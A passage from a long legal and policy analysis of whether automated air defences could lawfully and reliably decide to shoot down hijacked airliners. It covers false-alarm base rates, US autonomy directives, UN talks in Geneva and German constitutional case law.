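The officer would still have to find out whether anyone was inside. At the January hearing, Wissel called for every aircraft in the lower airspace to broadcast its identity and position, so that the authorities could see who was operating it and perhaps for what purpose. Such a signal could also show whether an air taxi was carrying passengers. But someone who took control of an air taxi might be able to make the signal report an empty cabin, or switch it off, as most of the September 2001 hijackers did with their transponders.

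## What can automated air defences decide today, and how often would they be wrong?

Computers already do much of the airspace monitoring, and some air defence systems can also choose a target and fire without a further human decision. Armed forces bought those systems to stop missiles, warplanes and drones. In peacetime air policing, people still decide whether to intercept an airliner, whether it is a threat and whether to shoot it down. Real renegade airliners are so rare that even a very accurate machine judging which airliners were threats would raise mostly false alarms.

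### Detecting, classifying, recommending and firing

An air defence must detect an object, classify it (as an airliner, a fighter, a missile or something else), recommend a response, and fire if a person or machine decides to. The label "automated" is not very informative unless we know which of these four tasks the computer performs.

Computers took over most of the detecting long ago. They combine echoes from several radars into a single track and keep updating it. They also do part of the classifying by comparing each track with the filed flight plans and the code from the aircraft's transponder. If these do not match, an officer has to find out why. In peacetime air policing, people do most of the recommending, and only people decide whether to fire.

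Some wartime systems, including the American Patriot missile battery and the Aegis combat system on warships, have automatic modes that cover all four tasks, because an incoming missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond. The operators watch and can stop an engagement if they notice in time that something is wrong.

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The criteria for that class were very broad because they had to cover many different missiles. The battery's crew made the final decision to fire, but they had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

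In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, as airliners do after take-off, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and the captain fired. Automating the classification might have helped in this case, but it contributed to the loss of the Tornado.

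The war in Ukraine has brought more automation, mostly in drones that attack targets on the ground. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that software that recognises targets and helps with navigation is already routine there. But a typical strike with a single small drone still takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to attack. The analysis says that nobody has fielded a drone that does the whole job alone, but later says that Russia is fielding "fully autonomous systems", which is not quite consistent.

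### Uncrewed aircraft that fire at other aircraft

Uncrewed aircraft can now carry out the last of the four tasks against a flying target, at least in tests. Janes reported that on 29 November 2025 a prototype of the Kızılelma, a Turkish jet-powered combat drone, detected a fast target drone with its own radar and hit it with a radar-guided missile near Sinop on the Black Sea. (Australian Defence Magazine dates the test a day earlier.) The manufacturer, Baykar, said no other platform had demonstrated air-to-air combat capability in this way. European Security & Defence (2025) objected that an American MQ-9 Reaper had shot down a target drone in November 2017.

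How much the aircraft did by itself matters more than whether it was the first. It had taken off in formation with five crewed F-16s, and TWZ's *Turkey’s Fighter-Like Kizilelma Drone Shot Down Aerial Target With Radar-Guided Missile* says nobody outside the programme knows how far crewed fighters controlled it. Australian Defence Magazine says it is also unclear how the Kızılelma acquired the target. The test therefore shows that an uncrewed aircraft can carry and guide the missile, but not that it can decide when to fire it.

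In February 2026 Baykar announced that a second type of drone, the slower Akıncı, had also shot down an aerial target, using a small Roketsan munition. Roketsan called this the first air-to-air interception by an armed drone, but Janes noted that Baykar had announced the Kızılelma's success less than three months earlier. In all these tests, the people on the range knew beforehand that the object being shot at was a target.

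Air policing mostly requires looking at an aircraft and communicating with its crew. In an undated paper, JAPCC proposes that NATO use uncrewed aircraft to inspect other uncrewed aircraft, either keeping them on alert like fighters or having them circle along the borders. Fighters are poorly suited to that job. Their radars were not designed for bird-sized objects, and Israeli F-16s received stall warnings when they slowed to shoot at a primitive drone.

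An uncrewed interceptor with a good camera could also fly beside an airliner, and for longer than a fighter could, but it would send back much the same picture that a fighter pilot sees. Over Greece in 2005, a fighter pilot saw a silent man in the captain's seat of the Helios airliner, and a sharper image would not have shown what the man wanted. JAPCC also describes a difficulty that arises only when the intercepted aircraft is a drone. An airliner's crew can see an interceptor's signals through the window, but a drone has nobody on board to see them, and if nobody can reach its operator, the only option left is to engage it.

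### What a flight path reveals

Software might look for renegade aircraft by analysing their flight tracks. Airliners broadcast their identity, position and altitude. Archives such as that of the OpenSky Network, a group of volunteers and researchers with radio receivers, hold these broadcasts from a vast number of flights. A program can learn normal traffic patterns from them and flag a flight that deviates.

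But the archives contain hardly any hijackings. Researchers can instead alter the recorded track of an ordinary flight and check whether the program detects the change, but this measures how well it detects attacks they have invented. A real hijacker may do something else, particularly one who knows that such a program exists.

Most abnormal flights are harmless. Pilots leave their planned route to avoid thunderstorms or to land with a sick passenger. On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The plane descended steadily without a controller's approval. A crew whose cabin has lost pressure also descends quickly, sometimes before telling anyone, and levels off at about 10,000 feet. For the first few minutes, a program given only the plane's track would have had trouble distinguishing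 the Germanwings descent from an emergency descent.

The track would have helped with some of the false alarms described earlier. The Air India flight to London was silent for a long time and the Corendon flight to Nuremberg sent the hijack code, but both kept to their planned routes. Software that gave the track enough weight might have rated them harmless. The same software could miss an attacker whose target lies near the airport, because the aircraft would be on a normal approach until the last minute or two.

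Programmers could also automate an existing set of criteria, such as Poland's eleven conditions of 2004. A computer would apply them instantly and without fatigue, but it would still flag as suspicious a crew who had correctly reported a broken radio.

### What the American rules require

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but the law of armed conflict applies to them as to any other weapon. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) notes that someone who activates such a weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where, which makes the duty to spare civilians harder to fulfil. In peacetime, the stricter rules of policing apply.

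The best-known national rule is the American Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, took effect on 25 January 2023. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if it can choose and attack targets by itself once switched on. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association points out that the directive does not define which levels are appropriate.

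A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass a review by senior officials before development and another before it enters service, but the deputy secretary of defence can waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The 2023 revision added a flowchart for these decisions and a working group to oversee the process, but Breaking Defense reported that the revision imposed no major new limits. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for it, told the publication that it did not prohibit any particular weapon system.

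The directive exempts an air defence system from the senior reviews if an operator supervises it and it engages only materiel, to protect a base or a crewed ship from a sudden or massed attack. The exemption suits a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, but it is poorly suited to shooting down an airliner, which is materiel with people inside.

The 2023 directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, requiring the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon had still not published a new version by the end of that month, according to Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian account of reporting by the Washington Post.

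CSIS wants the update to cover software as well as the weapons it commands. In an air defence, one program might classify an airliner as a renegade and pass it to a separate missile battery. Rules that covered only the battery would not apply to the program that had in effect chosen the target. Just Security thinks the directive needs tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, and complains that people use one term for three kinds of weapon. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks a target that an operator has selected, an operator-supervised weapon selects its own target while a person watches, and a fully autonomous weapon selects its own target without needing anyone to watch.

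American doctrine has moved towards human supervision of AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes targeting principles that the US military approved in April 2026 without announcing them. The principles describe future systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, whereas at present a human starts it. They also say that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets on its own, and that a human is always involved in critical decisions. This can be true despite the new doctrine, since the official was describing current practice.

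Some members of Congress want to turn parts of the directive into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that a defence bill would make some of the directive's testing rules binding and require the Pentagon to tell Congress about incidents involving autonomous weapons. But the bill does not define the human judgement required either.

Pressure to shoot faster is strongest for drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 5 November in which the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told senior officials to record any delay or refusal of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction". The memo concerns only uncrewed aircraft, where a mistake usually destroys only a machine. The same practice would be dangerous for airliners, because officials would have to account for every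 shot they delayed, while nobody would record the much larger number of harmless aircraft.

### The talks in Geneva

The United Nations has discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a new rule.

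In September 2026 government experts met in Geneva to agree on the elements of a possible instrument. Adevărul reported that the American and Russian delegations spent about 15 hours of the last day changing the draft, with the UN's cameras off and civil society groups out of the room. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that they removed a reference to ethics and requirements that systems work "predictably" and "reliably". It reports that they also removed a requirement that a person verify a target identified by AI before an attack, the provision that would have come closest to answering who decides.

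The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with a compromise that gives the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. About 100 states had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. It also reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and reminded governments that 163 states had called for an instrument at the General Assembly the month before. The Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those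 that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. How those rules would apply to a renegade airliner would still be open to argument, because the weapon would be aimed at the aircraft and not directly at the people aboard.

### How often would an alarm be right?

Rules that require testing raise the question of what a test could show. Suppose a program that sorts alerts into harmless flights and real renegades recognises 99 per cent of the renegades and wrongly flags only 1 per cent of the harmless flights. Most people would call it an excellent classifier.

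Now suppose there are 200 alerts a year and one real renegade every 20 years. Over those 20 years there would be 4,000 alerts, 3,999 of them harmless. The program will almost certainly flag the renegade, but it will also flag 1 per cent of the harmless aircraft, or about 40. When the alarm goes off, the chance that the aircraft is a renegade is therefore about 1 in 41, or 2.4 per cent.

The figure is low because harmless alerts far outnumber real ones. The share of alerts that are real, called the base rate, is 1 in 4,000 here. An alarm from this program makes a real attack about a hundred times more likely than it was before, which raises the probability to only about 1 in 40.

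Actual alert counts change the result only slightly. Germany's published figures for 2018 come to at least 80 cases. Adding Austria's 55 incidents and the Benelux average of about 20 gives a total of roughly 155 a year. The table keeps the assumption of one renegade in 20 years.

| Alerts a year | Renegades among alerts | False alarms in 20 years | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
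| 80 (Germany) | 1 in 1,600 | About 16 | 5.8% |
| 155 (with Austria and Benelux) | 1 in 3,100 | About 31 | 3.1% |
| 200 | 1 in 4,000 | About 40 | 2.4% |

The rate of one renegade in 20 years is a guess. It looks reasonable for Germany given the Frankfurt motor glider incident of 2003, but that aircraft had no passengers. Airliners that someone means to crash into a target are probably rarer, in which case an even smaller share of alarms would be correct.

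If a second program with the same accuracy used entirely independent information and also raised an alarm, the chance of a real attack would rise from 2.4 to about 71 per cent. A third would bring it above 99 per cent. Real evidence is rarely so independent, though. A single electrical fault can silence the radio, switch off the transponder and keep the crew too busy to notice a fighter, so three programs that each checked one of these signs would all raise alarms from the same innocent cause.

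Because real attacks are so rare, a duty officer who is right about 99 per cent of flights would also be wrong in most alarms. Officers in Germany have nevertheless handled hundreds of alerts without anyone shooting down an airliner, because they have responded to suspicion by sending fighters and clearing buildings rather than firing. Their record shows restraint, but we can't tell from it whether they would recognise a real attack in time.

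### What it would take to prove a better one

An engineer might consider a 1 per cent error rate too high and build a more accurate program. For at least 95 per cent of its alarms to be right, with 200 alerts a year, the program could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless alert in 77,000.

It would be very hard to show that the program meets this standard. Under a common rule of thumb, if a system makes no mistakes in a number of trials, one can be 95 per cent confident that its true error rate is below three divided by that number. To demonstrate a rate of 1 in 77,000, the program would have to judge about 230,000 harmless alerts without an error. At 200 alerts a year, this would take around 1,150 years.

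A country with fewer alerts would not finish any sooner, because the time needed depends on how rare renegades are. With 80 alerts a year, one false alarm in about 31,000 judgements would be acceptable. Showing that the program met this standard would take 92,000 faultless judgements, which would again take about 1,150 years to collect. If 30 countries with the same number of alerts pooled their data, they could finish in under 40 years, provided that the program and the traffic hardly changed in that time. If the software's makers updated it every few months, the count would have to restart each time.

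Testing a program on recorded air traffic would reveal little about the errors that matter, which occur among flights that have already fallen silent or done something odd. NATO's centres monitor up to 30,000 air movements a day and at that rate would reach 230,000 in about eight days, but most of those flights are normal. A program could classify millions of them correctly and still misjudge one in every hundred aircraft with broken radios.

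Simulations can generate any number of unusual flights, which makes them useful for finding faults. They cannot establish an error rate of 1 in 77,000, because nobody knows whether the simulated failures occur in the same proportions as real ones. They might not have included a case like the Helios flight, in which the pilots were unconscious and a flight attendant was at the controls.

The other half of the claim, that the program recognises 99 per cent of renegades, is even harder to verify. By similar reasoning, the program would have to identify about 300 real renegades without missing any. At one every 20 years, those would take some 6,000 years to appear. Engineers would have to test it on invented attacks instead, and real attackers would have good reason to behave differently.

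### What a rule that counts lives would do

A designer could program the machine to choose the action with fewer expected deaths instead of requiring near certainty. The earlier discussion of counting lives applied this calculation to a minister's decision. For a machine, someone has to write the rule in advance, which makes its consequences easier to trace.

As before, the threshold is the number of people on board divided by the combined number on board and in the target. The machine fires once the probability of a real attack exceeds this threshold. This assumes that a shot always works and hurts nobody on the ground, and that everyone on board a real renegade will die whether or not the aircraft is shot down.

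In *Terror*, there are 164 people on the airliner and 70,000 in the stadium, so this threshold is 164 ÷ 70,164, or about 0.23 per cent. The alarm that is right 2.4 per cent of the time is more than ten times over the threshold, so the machine would fire despite an almost 98 per cent chance that the aircraft was harmless.

| People in the target | The machine fires above | On an alarm that is right 2.4% of the time |
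|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | It waits |
| 6,600 | 2.4% | It is at the borderline |
| 10,000 | 1.6% | It fires |
| 70,000 | 0.23% | It fires |

If every alarm concerned a full airliner heading for a full stadium, a state that followed this rule for 20 years would shoot down about 40 harmless airliners, killing about 6,500 people. Working as intended, the rule would probably also stop the one real attack and save 70,000 people.

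Few alerts would involve a full stadium, and the machine would have to estimate where the aircraft would crash. Suppose the program estimates that a renegade aircraft has a one in a hundred chance of reaching the stadium and would otherwise hit open country. The expected number of victims on the ground falls to 700 and the threshold rises from 0.23 to 19 per cent, so the machine now waits. The estimate of the target can matter more than the accuracy of the classifier, and an aircraft heading for a large city has many possible targets ahead of it.

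The assumption that the passengers are doomed anyway, which takes up much of the legal argument, hardly affects the result. Even if everyone on board would survive a real attack, the threshold for the stadium would still be about 0.23 per cent, because 164 lives are so few beside 70,000. With 1,000 people in the target, the same change would raise it from 14 to 16 per cent. Less perfect shots would also leave the stadium threshold well below 2.4 per cent. It would be 0.47 per cent if firing saved the stadium only half the time, or 0.95 per cent if instead the wreckage killed 500 people on the ground.

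The designer could override the calculation and forbid the machine to fire unless it estimates the probability of an attack at 95 per cent or higher. This would protect most of the passengers on harmless flights if the machine's estimates were correct. Checking them would again require the 230,000 harmless alerts.

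## Could the decision over an occupied aircraft be given to a machine?

No court has ruled on whether a machine may decide to shoot down an aircraft with people on board. Still, it seems fairly clear that a machine may not be given this decision for an airliner carrying uninvolved people over Germany. Parliament may not give anyone the power to shoot down such an airliner, so no minister or officer has that power to pass on to a machine. This is an inference from the 2006 judgment, in which the judges had only human decision-makers in mind. It does not cover aircraft with only attackers on board, states that permit such shootdowns, or war.

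### A program is a decision made in advance

Suppose an air defence system could classify an aircraft as a renegade and fire without anyone's order. Somebody would have to decide beforehand when it fires. Engineers could write an explicit rule, such as a minimum probability of attack, or train the software on examples, in which case they might not be able to state the rule exactly. Either way, officials would switch the system on knowing that it could kill passengers.

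The Federal Constitutional Court held in 2006 that parliament may not create a statutory basis for killing uninvolved people on board, or classify such killings as lawful. A statute that let a machine fire at an airliner carrying passengers would do both. It would differ from Section 14(3) only in giving the minister's decision to software. The judges objected to that clause because the passengers can neither influence nor escape what the state does to them, which is equally true if a computer gives the order.

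The Basic Law allows the state to interfere with the right to life only on the basis of an act of parliament, so a government could not avoid the need for a statute by treating the firing threshold as a technical setting. Without a statute, the air force could not lawfully use the system even against a lone attacker.

The Court's ruling on dignity does not depend on how much the minister knows, so it would still apply if software provided better information. Supporters of automation might reply that the Court also distrusted the minister's information, but software could one day resolve only that concern. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal gave largely the same reasons in 2008, so better information should not change its ruling on dignity either.

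Brown and the Dorf on Law post accept that a shot may be right in an extreme case but oppose a statute permitting it. Their position also rules out a firing program, because engineers would have to write the permission into it before the emergency.

### Who could claim the excuse?

A German minister or pilot who shot down an aircraft without legal authority might still avoid punishment through the supra-legal excuse, which concerns personal guilt. The excuse cannot apply to a machine, which has no guilt. Walker-Munro and Assaad (2022) observe in *The Guilty (Silicon) Mind* that many scholars have argued that a machine cannot be held accountable for a crime because it lacks moral agency. A prosecutor would therefore look for the people behind the machine.

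The programmer would have a weak claim to the excuse, which is meant for people under extreme pressure. A programmer works in an office, perhaps years before the attack, and can ask for advice or turn the job down.

A German government panel, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, reached a similar conclusion about driverless cars. According to the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. Courts judge culpability afterwards, taking account of the special circumstances. The panel thought nobody could readily turn such a judgement into a general rule for programmers to apply in advance.

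An officer who activates the system at the start of a shift is in much the same position as the programmer, since no aircraft is threatening anyone yet. An officer who activates it because a particular airliner is minutes from a stadium faces the same conflict as Major Koch in *Terror*, and a court that excused Koch might excuse that officer too. But that officer has personally decided to kill the passengers and is using the machine only as a weapon. An officer who instead leaves the decision to fire to the machine has given up the decision of conscience for which scholars want to excuse Koch.

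The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons could leave nobody we can fairly hold responsible for a wrongful death, because the programmer did not choose the particular killing, the commander did not control it, and punishing the machine makes no sense. This problem seems less serious for a system for shooting down hijacked airliners than for a weapon that behaves unpredictably on a battlefield, because the people who approve the system know what it is for. German criminal law treats a killing as intentional if the person recognised that it might well happen and accepted it. A minister who had read the false-alarm figures and approved the system anyway could hardly claim not to have foreseen that it might shoot down a harmless airliner. It would be much harder to prove what each of several dozen engineers and officials had known.

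### A person at the button

A common proposal is to let the system recommend a shot and have an officer confirm it. In Germany this would not make the shot lawful, because neither the officer nor the minister has the power to kill the passengers. In states that allow the shot, it matters how much of the decision the officer really makes.

*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian deaths caused by teams of people and machines, sets three conditions for blaming someone: they must understand the situation, be able to intervene, and be free to decide. Someone misinformed by others is not to blame, unless they kept themselves ignorant. An officer who has 40 seconds to respond to a screen that reads "renegade, 96 per cent" would barely meet the first condition. The officer could press a button to stop the shot, but the screen would give no independent reason to do so.

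*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people supervised simulated drone flights under time pressure. It argues that if an AI offers its supervisor only one suitable and one unsuitable action, the supervision becomes ineffective and it is unreasonable to hold the supervisor morally responsible. Software that gave an officer a choice between firing and letting the aircraft hit a stadium would offer this kind of choice. It would already have decided the most doubtful point, whether the aircraft is a renegade at all.

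The same paper warns that supervisors who think of an AI as a moral agent may wrongly assume its recommendations already account for moral considerations. An officer might suppose the system had weighed the passengers' lives when it had only compared a flight path with a database. The participants watched videos and their choices had no real consequences, so the experiment is limited evidence of how officers on duty would behave.

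Confirmation can also be worthless if the officer has too little time to assess the situation. For cars, the Ethics Commission wanted designers to avoid abrupt handovers to the driver and to always make clear who is in control. An air defence system that analysed an aircraft for ten minutes and then gave an officer the last 30 seconds would create the same kind of abrupt handover.

Psychologists have studied whom the public would blame. In the 2019 study *AI in the Sky*, Bertram Malle and two colleagues described a planned missile strike on a terrorist compound that might kill a child. Cancelling the strike would protect the child but risk a terrorist attack. Each participant read that a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone had made the decision. About half of those who read about the drone were unwilling to judge it morally. Among participants who did judge the machines, more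 than 80 per cent thought the missile should be launched, as did more than 80 per cent of those who judged the human pilot.

The participants nevertheless blamed humans and machines differently, depending on whether they had launched or cancelled the strike. The researchers attributed this difference to assumptions about the chain of command. A pilot who launches can point to superiors who approved the strike, but people may not see a machine as being under orders in the same way. The participants answered before most people had used a conversational AI system, so attitudes may have changed.

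*Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) examined crashes that a driver, human or machine, could have prevented by stepping in. When a machine failed to step in, people blamed it less than they blamed a human for the same failure, and the researchers could not say why. They suggested that people may blame a machine only in the way they blame a forest fire for driving residents from their homes. Such surveys do not determine legal responsibility, but they give some reason for concern, because a government that expects less blame for a machine's mistake has less reason to prevent one.

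### Would speed justify handing over the decision?

In 2013 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the defence minister's emergency power, ruling that the decision belongs to the cabinet even when it is urgent. Urgency is therefore unlikely to justify giving the decision to a computer, even though the best practical argument for automation is that a machine can decide in seconds.

The 2013 order proves less than this suggests, because the judges were enforcing a division of powers between state bodies, not comparing human judgement with software. In 2006 they had explained the cabinet's role partly by the interests of the Länder. The cabinet also decides only whether to deploy the armed forces, and soldiers then carry out the individual measures.

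German law allows more delegation for those measures. In its memorandum on the drone amendment, the Bundesregierung says that powers over individual measures can be delegated down the chain of command when only one Land is in danger. Its example is the chief of the air force, a general under the minister's command who can explain his orders afterwards. But Section 15a does not expressly require a human to release each shot, so an officer who had ordered soldiers to stop an attacking drone could probably leave the timing of each shot to an automatic gun. Nobody in the chain of command has the power to order a full airliner shot down, so that power cannot be delegated.

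The cabinet also could not solve the problem with a standing order for all future attacks. The Court requires that the accident already be under way and that catastrophic harm be imminent, so somebody has to examine the particular case, which a cabinet cannot do when it approves a machine in advance.

### Who bears the doubt about who is on board?

The dignity ruling allows the state to fire at an aircraft with only attackers or nobody on board, but someone must first establish who is on board. The judges accepted that forecasts about public safety are never entirely certain. They held that if nothing indicates that uninvolved people are on board, the attackers are responsible for any remaining doubts, such as those about motive, because they set events in motion and can still stop them.

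This reasoning does not extend to doubt about whether passengers are aboard. A child asleep in the back of a stolen light aircraft did not cause that doubt and cannot resolve it. The state should therefore bear the burden of the doubt, although the Court did not expressly say so.

A firing rule that copied the phrase "no indications" would make a system with worse sensors freer to fire. Radar does not detect passengers, so a system with only radar would never find any indication of them and would be free to fire, while a system with a good camera might detect a second person in the cabin and hold fire. The program should instead require positive evidence that no uninvolved person is on board, and treat missing information as a reason to wait. This fits the other passage in the judgment, in which the Court had in mind situations where the authorities could reliably establish that everyone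 on board was an offender.

A drone weighing five kilograms is too small to carry a person, so an automatic gun that fired only at objects of that size would not endanger anyone on board. For larger aircraft, the reliability of a sensor's "empty" reports depends heavily on how many of the aircraft it examines are occupied, so a sensor that is adequate for one kind of target could be too unreliable for another. Suppose a sensor recognises 99 per cent of empty aircraft, but also reports 1 per cent of occupied ones as empty. If one in 1,000 of the aircraft it examines is occupied, only about one "empty" report in 99,000 will be wrong. If half are occupied, as might happen with pilotless air taxis, one in 100 will be wrong.

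Even if the system correctly found that only one person was on board, it would have to allow for the possibility that this person meant no harm. The Court reasoned that people who mean no harm can show it by turning away or landing after a warning. An automated interceptor would need to give that warning, allow time for a response and recognise the response. A pilot with damaged controls might manage only a shallow turn, which software could mistake for defiance.

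The state must also protect people on the ground from falling wreckage. A computer could probably estimate faster than an officer where the debris would land, and this would be a sensible use of automation. But it cannot calculate whether to accept the danger to a village under the flight path, because someone has to decide how much danger is acceptable.

### Why a driverless car is a poor precedent

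Germany already lets computers act in situations where someone may die. In 2021 parliament allowed driverless vehicles on public roads in approved areas. The current Road Traffic Act (Bundesministerium der Justiz, *Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909) requires such vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority. If the system cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it may not weigh their lives by personal characteristics, but the clause does not mention the number of people.

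The Ethics Commission had proposed a similar ban in 2017, covering age, gender, and physical or mental condition. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, but thought that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It argued that programmers do not know who will be in a future accident, so a program that reduces every road user's risk equally is in everyone's interest when it is written, including that of the people it later harms. The Commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the population even though it will injure a few people who cannot be identified beforehand.

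Someone could try to apply this argument to airliners, since a firing rule would also be written for people nobody can yet identify. The panel did not, and instead distinguished cars from the case of the Aviation Security Act. It said lawmakers should observe the 2006 judgment, though it acknowledged that the judgment was controversial. The distinction is not entirely convincing, because nobody knew who would be on the hijacked flight when parliament passed the Act either, and the Court still struck the clause down.

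The two cases differ more on the requirement that everyone's risk fall equally. People who fly every week would bear most of the risk of a false alarm, while the system would mainly benefit people in crowded buildings, some of whom never fly. In the stadium example above, a machine that counted lives would kill about 6,500 people on harmless flights over 20 years. By contrast, a car that brakes earlier makes the road safer for nearly everyone who uses it.

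The machines also have different purposes. A car's program is mostly meant to avoid collisions, and a death when it fails is an accident, whereas an air defence program that fires at an airliner is meant to destroy it. In an emergency, a car has a fraction of a second to react, too little for a human to take over, but a minister may have several minutes to decide whether to shoot down an airliner. A driverless car that reaches the limits of what it can handle must also be able to stop in the safest available place and switch on its hazard lights, and the nearest equivalent for an armed interceptor is to hold its fire.

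One of the panel's principles is that those who take part in creating the risks of transport must not sacrifice people who do not. This does not count against the airline passengers, even though they take part in air traffic and the people in the stadium do not. The hijackers created the danger, and the passengers, who only bought tickets, are not sacrificing anyone.

The panel left open a case closer to a renegade attack, in which several people are already in imminent danger. It thought it might be reasonable to require the choice that would kill the fewest people, but its members could not agree and asked for further research. Scholars who want to justify shooting down the airliner on the ground that everyone involved shares one danger could cite this passage, but it is an unresolved remark about cars and offers weak support against a judgment of the Constitutional Court.

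A more useful idea in the road traffic law is the human "technical supervisor", who must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve certain manoeuvres. According to the explanatory memorandum to the 2021 bill, published by the Deutscher Bundestag, the supervisor must be a natural person so that an institution's internal organisation cannot interfere with the job. The supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly and may be responsible for several. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must stop safely.

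The machine may therefore overrule the human to prevent harm. Air defence engineers could copy this arrangement by letting a computer block an officer's order to fire when it detects signs of passengers, but not letting it start an attack.

### Is being killed by a machine a separate wrong?

The objections so far are to killing passengers, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Some writers object to machines killing anyone, even a legitimate target. If they are right, a machine should not be allowed to decide to shoot down an aircraft carrying only attackers, although the 2006 judgment would allow a minister to do so under a suitable statute.

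Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called on states in 2013 to suspend developing lethal autonomous robots. He thought it might be wrong in itself to let a machine decide whom to kill, even a machine that followed the laws of war. He later argued that a machine reduces the people it kills to objects, because it processes them as data and has no humanity they can appeal to. Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2012 that people have a right not to be killed arbitrarily, and that a killing is arbitrary unless a human has considered the reasons for it. Sparrow added in 2016 that respect for an enemy requires some relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies.

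These arguments resemble the object formula but go further than the Court did. The judges said that the state respects attackers as responsible persons when it holds them to the consequences of their own decisions. A supporter of Heyns could reply that a computer does not hold attackers to their decisions, because it reacts to speed and heading and would react the same way to an empty aircraft.

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, who later gave evidence to the Ethics Commission, rejected this use of dignity in 2016. He thought people appeal to dignity too readily, and that it makes no difference to the victims whether a crewed or an autonomous aircraft kills them. The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey concluded in 2019 that opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because writers use the word in so many ways. She found other objections at least as strong, including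 doubts that such weapons can distinguish civilians from fighters.

Birnbacher's comparison is hard to rebut in air defence. A fighter pilot who fires a radar-guided missile from 20 kilometres away may see only a symbol on a display, and the attackers die in the same way as if a computer had fired. The officials who write the machine's rules could also think carefully beforehand about why attackers may be killed. It is therefore doubtful that using a machine in itself violates the attackers' dignity.

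Automation would still remove a safeguard, because a person can refuse to fire. German soldiers may disregard an order that violates human dignity, and the fighter pilots' union threatened to use that right in 2007. A minister determined to shoot down a full airliner unlawfully would have to find a willing pilot, but a machine built to obey would carry out the order. This practical objection does not depend on any particular theory of dignity.

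### A machine that never fires

Supporters of automation can reply that if engineers program a system never to shoot at an occupied aircraft, people in the stadium may die because of that instruction. The engineers would have chosen who dies as deliberately as if they had written the opposite instruction, so it seems unfair to call only one of these choices killing.

The engineers' choice would indeed affect who lives, but so does a cabinet's deliberate decision not to shoot, and the Court accepted that result. In its view, the state has wide discretion in how it protects the people on the ground, but it may use only constitutional means, which exclude killing the passengers. If the instruction is not to fire, the hijackers do the killing. Anyone who rejects this distinction for machines should also reject it for ministers, so the disagreement is with the 2006 judgment and has little to do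 with software.

People who reject the distinction still have a reason to prefer the ban. Nearly all alerts are harmless, so an instruction not to fire is almost always right, while a program that fires has to identify a very rare event correctly. But these people would have to change their minds if the identification became reliable enough.

A machine that never fires at occupied aircraft could still help people on the ground. It could predict likely targets, warn hospitals, stop trains outside a threatened station and tell stadium staff which exits to open. Its mistakes would cost money and might injure people in a crush, but officials could accept many more false alarms from it than from a weapon. The state's duty to protect gives it a strong reason to build such a system, and doing so would not violate the passengers' rights.

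### Where the law permits the shot

The German argument about missing powers does not apply in a state that allows its leaders to shoot down a renegade airliner, but the law on lethal force still makes automation difficult. States bound by the European Convention on Human Rights must show that the force was absolutely necessary in the particular case. If a machine fired because an aircraft had crossed a threshold, the government would have to explain why crossing it made force absolutely necessary against that flight, given the people on board and the time left.

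In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers in Gibraltar honestly believed they had to shoot, and found the violation in how others had planned the operation. A machine has no honest belief that could count in the government's favour, so a case about one would probably depend entirely on the planning, including what the designers knew about false alarms and why nobody had kept the power to stop the shot. This is an inference, since the court has not decided a case about an autonomous weapon.

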